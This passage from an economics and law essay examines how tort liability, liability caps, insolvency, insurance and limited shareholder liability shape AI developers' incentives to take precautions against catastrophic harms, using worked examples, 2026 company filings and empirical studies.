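A pandemic would be hard to trace to an AI developer. Investigators would have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate or came from a laboratory accident, identify the people responsible and find out whether they had used AI. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that the model supplied something those people could not have found in scientific papers or learned from another model. If they had run a modified copy of an open-weight model on their own computers, there might be no record of what they asked it.

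Foreseeability might be easier for plaintiffs to prove. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, so the company would struggle to argue that nobody had foreseen such misuse. Courts have also recognized duties to keep dangerous things away from criminals. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that an organization possessing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan thinks similar reasoning could apply to a developer that let someone steal a dangerous model, though plaintiffs would still need to link the stolen model to the outbreak.

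These differences affect what a liability cap would do. Suppose again that an accident would cause $100 billion of harm and courts expect $300 million of precautions. At a q of 65 percent, a developer meets that standard without a cap but spends only about $26 million under a $10 billion cap. At 7 percent, it spends about $36 million without the cap and nothing with it. At 1 percent, it spends nothing either way. A cap would therefore weaken precautions most against disasters that victims can trace to the developer, such as an escaped agent that disables a power grid. It may make little difference to precautions against an untraceable pandemic, because liability may provide almost no incentive to take them even without a cap.

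### Rules that make proof easier

Courts already have ways to help plaintiffs who lack evidence, such as inferring carelessness from the event itself. In Axios's report, the law professor Anat Lior says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for general-purpose models, called the behavioral malfunction doctrine. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

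Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, behavior that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or behavior that contradicts the developer's own intentions for the model. The choice of definition affects whether misuse counts as a malfunction. If a developer trained a model to refuse to help hackers and it competently helps one anyway, it has malfunctioned by the last definition, even though it did what its user wanted.

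The doctrine helps only with proving carelessness. If it raised the chance of proving carelessness from 60 to 90 percent in the table, q would rise from 22 to 32 percent for suicides but stay near 1 percent for the pandemic. Under Ramakrishnan's second proposal, developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law forbids people to do, even when the resulting harm is economic or emotional. The defrauded customer could then sue, but would still have to prove causation.

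Courts can also relax the proof of causation. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning, because nobody can prove what someone would have done. Ramakrishnan also cites a 1962 case in which a sailor fell overboard and the ship's captain made no attempt to rescue him. The sailor had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing, and nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. By analogy, a court might not insist on proof that a skipped safety test would have prevented a particular injury. This is a good answer to Weil's claim that the problem requires strict liability, but it depends on judges extending the precedents, and developers cannot be sure in advance that they will.

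Such presumptions help little when the victim cannot tell whose model was involved. Courts have occasionally used market-share liability to address that problem. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed it for daughters harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The daughters could not identify which company had made the pills, so each manufacturer could owe damages in proportion to its share of sales.

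This approach suits AI models poorly because they differ in their capabilities and safeguards, whereas many companies made DES to the same formula. A developer's share of sales may be unrelated to its share of misuse. The incentive to prevent harm is also weak. If a developer with a quarter of the market prevents $100 of harm, its liability falls by only $25, so it behaves as though q were 25 percent. That would still be a stronger incentive than developers have now for harms that victims can almost never trace.

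The European Union has written some of these ideas into legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people need not prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if a company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a plaintiff may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

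These rules would help most with suicides and other injuries to people who use a commercial chatbot. They would do less for the other three cases. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive does not cover purely economic loss or models that a developer keeps for internal use, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A developer can also generally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defense may matter greatly for models whose makers do not fully understand their behavior. And the presumptions apply only once a victim has identified a product to blame, which someone infected in a pandemic might never be able to do.

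## Whether developers could pay

A plaintiff who wins in court can collect only what the developer has. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. Shavell's 1986 paper showed that such a company ignores damages beyond its assets, so insolvency works like a statutory cap on liability.

Being short of money can also make a company more careful. Trout cites a 1990 paper by T. Randolph Beard, who pointed out that limited assets act as a subsidy for precautions. Suppose an accident has a 40 percent chance of happening and would bankrupt the company. Of each dollar the company spends on care, 40 cents would on average have gone to victims anyway, so the dollar costs its owners 60 cents. If the company has $70 million to lose and the harm would be $100 million, it takes as much care as a company that pays full price for precautions and has $117 million to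 lose, which is more care than it would take if it could pay the full $100 million.

The subsidy shrinks as an accident becomes less likely. When the probability is 2 percent, a dollar spent on care costs the owners 98 cents, and the company behaves as though it had about $71 million at stake. Beard's effect is therefore negligible for tail risks, and a shortage of assets reduces care.

### Trout's $20 billion test

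In 2025 Trout asked whether a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt each of the leading developers. The figure is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, with net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would easily survive such a judgment. Smaller companies such as Mistral, with revenue of about $30 million, would almost certainly go bankrupt.

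Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI probably lacked the cash, but either company might have raised the money if the judgment didn't frighten investors into selling. Trout thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay, largely because it had the backing of Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion. That seems too optimistic, because the law generally protects owners from a company's debts, so Musk could have declined to pay.

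These companies have since become much richer. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, finds $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the figure at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. Anthropic's public share sale in November raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Some of that went to existing shareholders selling their own stakes, but Anthropic could have paid a $100 billion judgment in cash even before the sale.

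OpenAI is still private, and its cash balance is less clear. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a funding round in November. The company also expects to spend far more than it earns. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports a projected cash shortfall of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. OpenAI therefore depends on outside money whether or not anyone sues it, and a $20 billion judgment would add about 7 percent to the shortfall.

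xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in its own public offering in June. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). All of the largest developers could now probably find $20 billion.

This makes a legal cap matter more than it did in 2025. Suppose an accident would do more than $200 billion of harm, the developer is certain to be held liable, and the risk formula is the same as in the earlier $100 billion example. A developer that can raise only $8 billion spends about $47 million on precautions with or without a $10 billion cap. A developer that can raise $200 billion spends about $369 million without the cap and $69 million with it, which increases the risk from 0.05 percent to 1 percent. Supporters of a cap can no longer argue that it would take little away from Anthropic's exposure,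 as they reasonably could in early 2025, when the company could not have paid much more than the cap anyway. They can still make that argument about small developers.

Trout's thought experiment, in which Sam Altman and Elon Musk had to keep up to $80 billion in cash for accidents, also needs updating, because Anthropic now holds more than that without any such rule. Trout's underlying objection is that the judgment-proof model includes only the money a company has today, and omits the future profits its owners would also lose in bankruptcy. Those profits are most of what the owners of a company valued by investors at $1.5 trillion could lose, which is a reason to think large judgments could worry them.

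### Shareholders' money and borrowed money

Frontier developers have raised much of their money by selling shares, and they could sell more to pay a judgment. That would replace the money, but the existing owners would still bear the loss. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion owes $100 billion in damages and sells $100 billion of new shares to pay. If the new investors pay a fair price, they lose nothing, and the existing owners are left with a smaller stake in the company, worth $1.4 trillion.

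Debt protects owners more than equity does, because part of the loss falls on lenders and victims. The table shows a company with $200 billion in assets that owes $100 billion in damages. The last column uses the same risk formula and assumes the company considers only what its owners could lose.

| Company's debt before the accident | Owners lose | Victims receive if lenders have no collateral | Victims receive if lenders have collateral | Spending on precautions |
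|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $300 million |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $80 billion | $50 billion | $230 million |
| $190 billion | $10 billion | $69 billion | $10 billion | $69 million |

The company with $190 billion of debt takes as little care as a debt-free company whose liability is capped at $10 billion. On this reasoning, liability is more effective at making companies take care when their funding comes from shareholders rather than lenders.

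Easy access to new money could still weaken the incentive if managers fear bankruptcy more than a lower share price. A chief executive who expects investors to rescue the company after any accident has less to fear than one who would lose the company. But Trout notes that investors could try to sell after a catastrophe instead of putting in more money, and a company's valuation can fall quickly when the accident casts doubt on its future.

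*OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. Its finances are less safe for victims than those figures suggest, because developers have promised enormous sums to the companies that supply their computing power. Tully counts $630 billion of such contracts at Anthropic, of which about 70 percent, or $441 billion, is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI projects spending about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure through 2030, with partners financing much of the construction.

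In a US bankruptcy, accident victims are generally paid after lenders with collateral and alongside suppliers. Suppose a developer with $200 billion in assets went bankrupt owing $441 billion under computing contracts and $100 billion to victims. If the suppliers claimed the full amount, both groups would receive 37 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get $37 billion. The suppliers would probably claim less, since they could rent the computing capacity to someone else. If that halved their claims, the victims would get about $62 billion.

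These contracts affect deterrence differently than compensation. While business is good, the developer is paying for capacity that earns revenue. If an accident drives customers away, the developer must keep paying and the owners' stake shrinks quickly, so they have less to lose from damages. A developer with no debt can therefore resemble the indebted companies in the table by the time a judgment arrives.

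A developer's ability to pay also depends on what it owns. Trout observes that much of an AI startup's value lies in algorithms and staff, which victims would struggle to turn into money. Employees can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Anthropic has started to buy some of the chips it uses, which creditors could sell, but its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million.

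### Insurance and indemnities

Insurance can let a company pay for more harm than its own assets would cover. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. But those policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim.

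Anthropic warns investors about the same gap. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also says that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. By Trout's figures, US property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion in surplus for all their risks combined, so a single $1 trillion accident could use up nearly all of it.

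Anthropic had to pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses, often a customer's, without a limit on the amount. Indemnities increase a developer's exposure because it may have to pay damages even when the plaintiff sued somebody else. After a catastrophe, they would also add to the claims on the same pool of money.

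A lack of insurance is bad for victims, but it can improve deterrence when a developer is able to pay, because the developer then bears the loss itself. Compulsory insurance may work better for a company that cannot pay. Trout explains that premiums turn a distant loss, most of which the company could escape, into a bill it must pay now. This gives the company a reason to take more care, provided that the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the price. The company has little reason to buy such cover voluntarily, because the insured losses would mostly fall on others.

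### What happened when Texas made drillers post bonds

Evidence from oil and gas drilling suggests that making small companies able to pay changes their behavior. Operators have to plug wells that stop producing, because unplugged wells may leak into groundwater. A small operator could take the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state to pay for the cleanup. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring operators in general to post bonds, under which an insurer or other guarantor promises to pay if the operator doesn't.

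Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), which Trout cites as evidence that such mandates can improve outcomes, used state records to track producers' output and environmental performance as the requirement took effect. In an earlier version of the study, Boomhower estimated that the requirement pushed about 6 percent of producers out of the industry immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut oil production by about 4 percent on average, while the largest did not cut production. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater contamination, improved sharply.

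The pattern fits Shavell's theory well. The bonds changed the behavior of companies that could have escaped their debts and had little effect on companies that could already pay. Some of the improvement came from companies drilling more carefully, and some came from wells passing to larger companies with better records.

Applied to AI, the Texas results support requiring small developers to carry insurance or hold reserves, and they suggest that the same requirement would have little effect on Google. They are less informative about catastrophes. Guarantors can estimate the cost of cleaning up abandoned wells because such wells are common and easy to trace to their owners, but nobody has comparable data on AI disasters.

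Companies can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work into businesses that cannot pay damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous industries as liability for long-term harms grew. A wealthy AI developer could similarly leave the riskiest uses of its models to small customers, although its indemnities to them and its duty of care might still expose it to lawsuits.

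### Harms that no company could pay for

Some disasters would cost more than any developer could pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives two reference points: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash before its public offering would have roughly covered the damage from Katrina, but less than 1 percent of the cost of the pandemic.

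Under Weil's proposal, developers would pay punitive damages for near misses, before a catastrophe happens. A large developer could pay the $2 billion award in Weil's drug-trial example, which reflects a small risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The scheme could therefore give developers an incentive to prevent even human extinction, although nobody could sue after it happened.

The scheme can cover larger risks when developers are richer. If there were only ten near misses for every catastrophe, each would have to cost the developer a tenth of the catastrophic harm. A company that could pay $20 billion would then face the full cost of risks up to $200 billion, and one that could pay $200 billion would face the full cost of risks up to $2 trillion. But after paying an award that large, either company would have little left to pay a second.

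The scheme has other limits. In the drug-trial example, punitive damages are 200 times compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards significantly above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Weil also acknowledges that the scheme fails for dangers that give no warning before a disaster. It also doesn't reach a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurs, unless other countries agree to enforce the judgment. The scheme could coexist with a cap on damages that did not also restrict punitive damages, since a cap of $10 billion per event would leave the $2 billion award intact.

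Friedman proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, in proportion to their measured risk. If the harm was $500 billion and the responsible developer could pay $200 billion, a competitor that accounted for a quarter of the other developers' total risk would owe $75 billion of the remaining $300 billion. Friedman expects this threat to make developers monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems.

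The developer that caused the harm gains no new incentive, because it still can't lose more than it has. The extra deterrence has to come from its competitors, who may be unable to see or stop what happens inside another company. Friedman suggests estimating each company's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These measure a developer's size, so a company that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share unless the formula also accounted for precautions.

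Friedman considers letting the shared fund pay before the responsible developer goes bankrupt, because the developer's collapse might interrupt valuable safety work or hand its technology to less scrupulous owners. If the fund paid for damages above a fixed threshold, that threshold would in effect cap the developer's liability, and its competitors would cover the rest. To restore some of the developer's incentive to prevent harm, Friedman suggests treating the payments as loans that it must repay.

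The proposal also applies only if a court first finds someone liable. If victims had only a 1 percent chance of proving liability for a pandemic, as in the earlier example, other developers would have little reason to fear paying a share of the damages.

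## What shareholders stand to lose

If a company runs out of money before it has paid its victims, they can rarely collect the rest from its shareholders, even rich ones. Under limited liability, shareholders lose at most what they invested, however much harm the company does, while their possible gains have no limit. Someone who invests $10,000 in a developer loses $10,000 if it causes a $1 trillion disaster, and makes $990,000 if the shares rise a hundredfold.

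### A gamble that pays only for the owners

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion, with no debt, could release a model early. The early release has a 90 percent chance of adding $50 billion to the company's value and a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. On average, it adds $45 billion in value and does $100 billion of harm, a net loss of $55 billion to society as a whole.

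The owners, however, would lose only their $200 billion company in an accident, and the victims would bear the other $800 billion. The owners' average loss from accidents is therefore only $20 billion, so they gain $25 billion on average by releasing early.

The table compares this result with the results under two other rules. It assumes that courts always hold the developer liable and that damages are the owners' only loss from an accident.

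| Rule | Owners' loss in an accident | Owners' average result | Highest accident risk at which owners still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners pay for all the harm | $1 trillion | −$55 billion | 4.8% |
| Limited liability | $200 billion | +$25 billion | 20% |
| Limited liability and a $10 billion cap | $10 billion | +$44 billion | 83% |

Limited liability distorts the decision more when the company is worth less. If the developer were worth $1.5 trillion and could raise money against that value, its owners would bear the whole $1 trillion and would reject any risk above 4.8 percent, as they would without limited liability. If its value had fallen to $20 billion, they would gain from the release at any risk up to 71 percent.

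### Whether shareholders should pay

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) is the classic defense of limited liability. If shareholders could lose their homes over a company's debts, they would have to watch its managers closely, and also one another, because creditors would pursue the richest shareholders first. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, which would make it hard for a stock market to set a single price. People would also hesitate to spread their savings over many companies when each one could ruin them.

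These arguments are strongest for debts to lenders, who can charge more interest if they fear that a company won't repay them. A stranger whom the company injures never had the chance to negotiate. That difference is central to Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 paper, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, which proposes keeping limited liability for contracts but ending it for torts. Shareholders would pay any unpaid tort damages in proportion to their stakes (pro rata).

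Suppose the $200 billion developer pays out everything it has after doing $500 billion of harm. An investor with 15 percent of the shares would owe $45 billion of the remaining $300 billion, and someone who had held $20,000 of shares would owe $30,000.

A pro rata rule avoids several of the problems that Easterbrook and Fischel raised. No shareholder pays more because another is broke, so investors don't need to know how rich the other shareholders are, and a share carries the same liability for every buyer. Investors could still owe more than they invested, so they would pay less for shares in dangerous companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money, which is harmful if the business is worthwhile but beneficial if it survives only because strangers bear its losses.

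Collecting the money from shareholders would be difficult. *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, by Hansmann and Kraakman, responds to Janet Cooper Alexander's objection that state courts often have no power over shareholders living elsewhere. A federal law might solve this. Joseph Grundfest, another critic, predicted that shares in dangerous companies would end up with investors beyond the reach of American courts. Companies already arrange their affairs to avoid liability. Hansmann and Kraakman note that tobacco and hazardous waste companies had put their riskiest businesses into separate subsidiaries, and that after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Shell planned to hire contractors to ship its crude oil.

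The Regulatory Review's *Passing Liability to States of Incorporation* (2025) describes a different remedy, proposed by the legal scholar Andrew Verstein, in which the state where a company incorporated would pay the damages that the company could not. Shareholders would keep their protection unless the state chose to make them cover those damages. The state would in effect be a backstop that can also change the rules for the companies it charters. This would suit ordinary bankruptcies better than an AI catastrophe, since Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, could not pay $300 billion.

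### What factories did after the Bestfoods ruling

A 1998 Supreme Court decision let economists observe what companies do when their owners become better protected from liability. The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and cleanup can cost more than the polluter has. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, for example, but the company filed for bankruptcy and the agency recovered only a fraction.

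Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a parent company had to pay when the bankrupt polluter was its subsidiary. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. Others held it liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that a parent had to pay only if it had committed such abuse or had run the polluting facility itself.

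The ruling gave new protection to parent companies with plants in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the two groups of plants before and after the ruling, using data from 1994 to 2003 on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. It compared plants that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, so that a company-wide change of policy or a decline in the use of one chemical would not distort the result.

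Toxic releases into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at the plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to the others. Those plants also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to improve their production processes to reduce pollution, for example by modifying equipment. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the companies seem to have taken less care while keeping their activity level the same.

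Two further comparisons support this explanation. Plants with no parent company could not benefit from the ruling, and their releases did not rise. Among subsidiaries, the increase came from those with weaker credit scores, which were the most likely to leave a parent to pay.

The size of the increase in pollution is much less certain. Nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground releases, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. The 5 to 9 percent increase is the change in that logarithm relative to its average, and does not convert directly into pounds. Poisson regression, a common alternative that uses the pounds themselves, gives a slight fall in releases on the same data, with a margin of error from a fall of about 27 percent to a rise of about 25 percent. That result neither confirms nor rules out the original finding. The decline in process improvements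 does not have this problem, because the data record only whether a plant made one. The study is therefore better evidence that companies took less care than of how much more they polluted.

Investors appear to have valued the protection. Shares in the parent companies with the most to gain from it rose about 1 percent more than other parents' shares in the days around the Supreme Court hearing, though they did not rise again when the Court announced its decision.

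*Bestfoods* reduced parent companies' exposure only to the largest losses, those a subsidiary could not pay itself. A cap on AI developers' liability would do the same. Companies responded to the ruling even though other federal rules on toxic waste still applied to their plants. But Superfund cleanups cost $43 million on average and, like the abandoned wells in Texas, were common and usually easy to trace to an owner. The evidence therefore bears most directly on AI accidents that victims could trace to a developer.

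The ruling also suggests that a large technology company might limit its exposure by placing its riskiest AI work in a subsidiary with few assets. Easterbrook and Fischel's defense of limited liability is weak here, because a parent company can monitor a business it owns much more cheaply than thousands of small shareholders can. A parent whose own staff ran the subsidiary's systems might still be liable if courts applied the reasoning of *Bestfoods* to AI.

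### Bankers who could lose their own money

In the Bestfoods study, the people who ran the plants did not pay for the cleanup themselves. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England bank managers who had their own money at risk between 1867 and 1880. States in the region had passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law passed, so a banker who had married earlier could still lose what his wife had brought to the marriage.

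Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Recently married managers may have differed in other ways, such as being younger, but the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which is hard to explain by age alone.

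Shareholders' liability also seems to have affected how likely banks were to get into distress. In some states, shareholders of a failed bank had to pay in extra money, often up to the face value of their shares. *Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighboring states during the Great Depression. Banks with ordinary limited liability were 29 percent more likely to get into distress than banks whose shareholders owed more. For example, if 10 percent of the banks with extra liability got into distress, about 13 percent of those with limited liability would have.

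These results suggest that liability can have a substantial effect when it falls on the people who make decisions or can influence them. However, banks are an easier case than AI developers because bad loans are common and a small bank's shareholders might well have known its manager.

### Investors who own a little of everything

Most large investors spread their money over many companies, so they lose little if one is ruined, but they still have reason to care about liability. If a developer's expected damages rise by $1 billion, an investor with 1 percent of its shares is $10 million poorer, whatever else that investor owns. Diversification removes the extra caution that comes from fear of ruin, which brings investors closer to the standard model, in which only the average loss matters.

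Venture capital funds depend on rare successes. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups and 19 fail, it still makes two and a half times its money if the other returns $500 million. A safety delay that lowered one startup's chance of such a success from 5 to 4 percent would cost the fund $5 million on average. If a startup fails, the fund loses $10 million whether or not the startup leaves $10 billion in unpaid damages. Such a fund has reason to prefer speed, and a liability cap far above the value of its startups would hardly affect the fund.

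A catastrophe that damages the whole economy reduces the value of almost everything a diversified investor owns. Condon (2021) argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that such investors should want companies to avoid harming the investors' other holdings, and uses this to explain why large funds have pressed oil producers to cut emissions. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, funds such as BlackRock and Vanguard will accept lower profits at one company if that protects enough of their other holdings. Gosling (2024) calls this universal ownership theory in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*.

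A diversified fund might own 5 percent of the $200 billion developer and $1 trillion of other shares. A $1 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would destroy the developer and cut the value of all other shares by 20 percent. The precaution would cost the fund $50 million through its stake in the developer and save it about $210 million on average. An investor who owned the whole developer and nothing else would pay $1 billion to save $200 million. The fund should therefore support a precaution that the sole owner would reject.

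The fund's interest in safety hardly depends on the law, because harm from the developer's AI would lower the value of the fund's other shares whether or not a court makes the developer pay. If the victims are companies the fund also holds shares in, damages mostly move money from one of its holdings to another. A liability cap would leave the fund's incentive almost unchanged, and supporters of caps could reasonably point to that incentive as a substitute for liability.

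It is an unreliable substitute, though. The fund loses money only when harm reduces company profits, and an accident could kill thousands of people without moving the stock market much. The fund also owns chip makers, cloud providers and businesses that use AI, so slowing a developer down could reduce the value of its other holdings. Even index funds own only part of the world economy, often a part that is less vulnerable than the rest.

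Large investors may also fail to act on their interest. ECGI's *The battle for investor influence* reports Condon's later view that antitrust law, duties to clients and conflicts of interest within fund companies all hinder them. No investor takes responsibility for overseeing companies on behalf of the rest. Overseeing AI developers is probably harder than overseeing oil producers, because outsiders can measure a producer's emissions but can see little of a developer's precautions.

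### Who steers an AI developer

What shareholders stand to lose matters only if they can influence safety decisions. At Anthropic their power is limited. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that a special class of share will let the founders largely run it for as long as they stay, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that oversees it. An index fund that wanted more testing before a release could ask for it but could not outvote the founders.

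Founders have much more to lose from a large judgment than a diversified fund does, because most of their wealth is usually in one company. But limited liability protects everything else they own. The New England bankers who had married before the new property laws did not have this protection. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki proposes making the people who control a company liable for its torts, whether or not they own shares. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit, whereas holding each shareholder liable pro rata might require thousands. Whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, so a founder could not escape by leaving before the harm appeared. The founders of a frontier developer could pay only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe, but the prospect of losing everything they owned might affect them more than a larger loss spread across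 millions of shareholders.

Cloud companies are better placed than most investors to influence developers. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. They have the expertise to ask about safety, and the developers depend on their computing power. They also earn money when a developer trains and runs more models, so they may be less willing than other shareholders for it to slow down. Under current law, the companies could lose their investment and some of their sales after a catastrophe, but victims would have no claim on the rest of the companies' assets merely because the companies owned shares. A pro rata rule would affect them more than almost any other investor, since they could afford to pay and would be easy to sue.

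Investors without votes can still influence a developer that needs their money. If they feared a large judgment, they would pay less for new shares, which would matter to a company like OpenAI that expects to keep raising money. Share prices around the Bestfoods hearing suggest that investors respond to changes in liability. It is less clear whether a developer could win them back by being more careful, because investors cannot compare developers' containment systems as easily as they can read a new law or a court ruling.

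Employees know more about a developer's precautions than outside shareholders do, and they often hold much of their wealth in the company. Someone with $5 million in a single developer's shares has good reason to fear a judgment that could make those shares worthless. Stock options can instead encourage risk-taking. Suppose an employee has options to buy shares at $100, the current price. A cautious plan keeps the price at $100, while a risky plan gives equal chances of $150 and $40. The risky plan costs shareholders $5 a share on average, but it makes each option worth $25 on average instead of nothing.

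Akey and Appel found this pattern among the companies in their study. Pollution rose mainly at companies where executives' pay increased most with swings in the share price, though those companies also differed in other ways. The effect was about three times as large at plants with publicly traded parent companies, perhaps because public companies pay their executives more in shares and options. That makes it hard to predict how Anthropic's stock market listing will change its response to liability. Its staff had much of their wealth in its shares before the listing, and as they sell, they will have less to lose from a judgment against the company.

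## Reputation, customers, staff and regulators

An accident can cost a developer a great deal even if no court orders it to pay damages. Customers and researchers may leave for competitors. Investors may want a larger share of the company for the same money. If a developer worth $1 trillion raises $50 billion, its existing owners give up a little under 5 percent of the company, but if an accident has halved its value first, they give up about 9 percent. Governments may also restrict what the developer can sell.

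Companies warn investors about damage to their reputation and competitiveness as well as lawsuits. Microsoft's 2018 annual report said that flawed AI could bring "competitive harm, legal liability, and brand or reputational harm" (quoted in *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026). *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar applications, found damage to the operator's reputation in almost 90 percent of incidents and legal liability in just over 10 percent. These figures probably exaggerate the importance of reputation, because embarrassing failures are more likely to make the news. Some operators were also businesses using a chatbot, such as the parcel company DPD, rather than AI developers.

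### Adding lost company value to the example

All of these losses lower the value of the company, so the earlier example can treat them as a single sum, R. The developer now minimizes

x + p(x) · (q · D + R)

Customers can leave without waiting for a verdict, so R is not multiplied by q, the chance of being held liable. Suppose the $100 billion accident would also reduce the developer's value by $50 billion (R), whether or not it is held liable, and q is 0.3. Without a cap, the developer has $80 billion at stake ($30 billion in expected damages plus the $50 billion) and spends about $277 million on precautions. With the $10 billion cap, it has $53 billion at stake and still spends about $236 million, whereas the same cap eliminated spending when damages were the only threat.

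The table shows how much depends on the size of R. Each cell gives spending on precautions, with the remaining risk in brackets.

| Loss of company value (R) | No cap | $10 billion cap | No liability at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $179 million (0.33%) | Nothing (2%) | Nothing (2%) |
| $5 billion | $195 million (0.29%) | $47 million (1.3%) | Nothing (2%) |
| $20 billion | $230 million (0.2%) | $153 million (0.43%) | $139 million (0.5%) |
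| $50 billion | $277 million (0.13%) | $236 million (0.19%) | $230 million (0.2%) |

Even in the bottom row, the cap adds more to the expected harm to other people (about $64 million) than it saves the developer on precautions ($41 million). In the top row, it adds almost $1.7 billion to that expected harm. The argument for a cap is therefore good if R is large but poor if R is $5 billion.

R can also be smaller than it looks, because customers can punish a developer only if they know it caused the harm. If they had a one in ten chance of finding out, a $50 billion loss would affect the developer's decisions as much as a guaranteed loss of $5 billion.

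### How much companies lose after an accident

Economists usually estimate reputational losses from share prices. They measure how much market value a company loses when bad news breaks, subtract the legal penalties and other direct costs, and attribute the rest to investors expecting customers, suppliers or lenders to treat the company less favorably.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that airlines' shares fell after crashes that were the airline's own fault, but not noticeably after other crashes. Some of the fall presumably reflected expected damages and higher insurance premiums, but passengers also have an obvious reason to avoid an airline with careless pilots.

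*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010) gives other examples of sales falling sharply after products endangered customers. Firestone's worldwide tire sales halved after a recall, and Mattel's sales fell by 19 percent after it recalled toys tainted with lead. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons, and by late December the share had recovered to 24 percent. Customers abandoned Tylenol even though a criminal had poisoned the capsules, which makes the case similar to misuse of an AI model.

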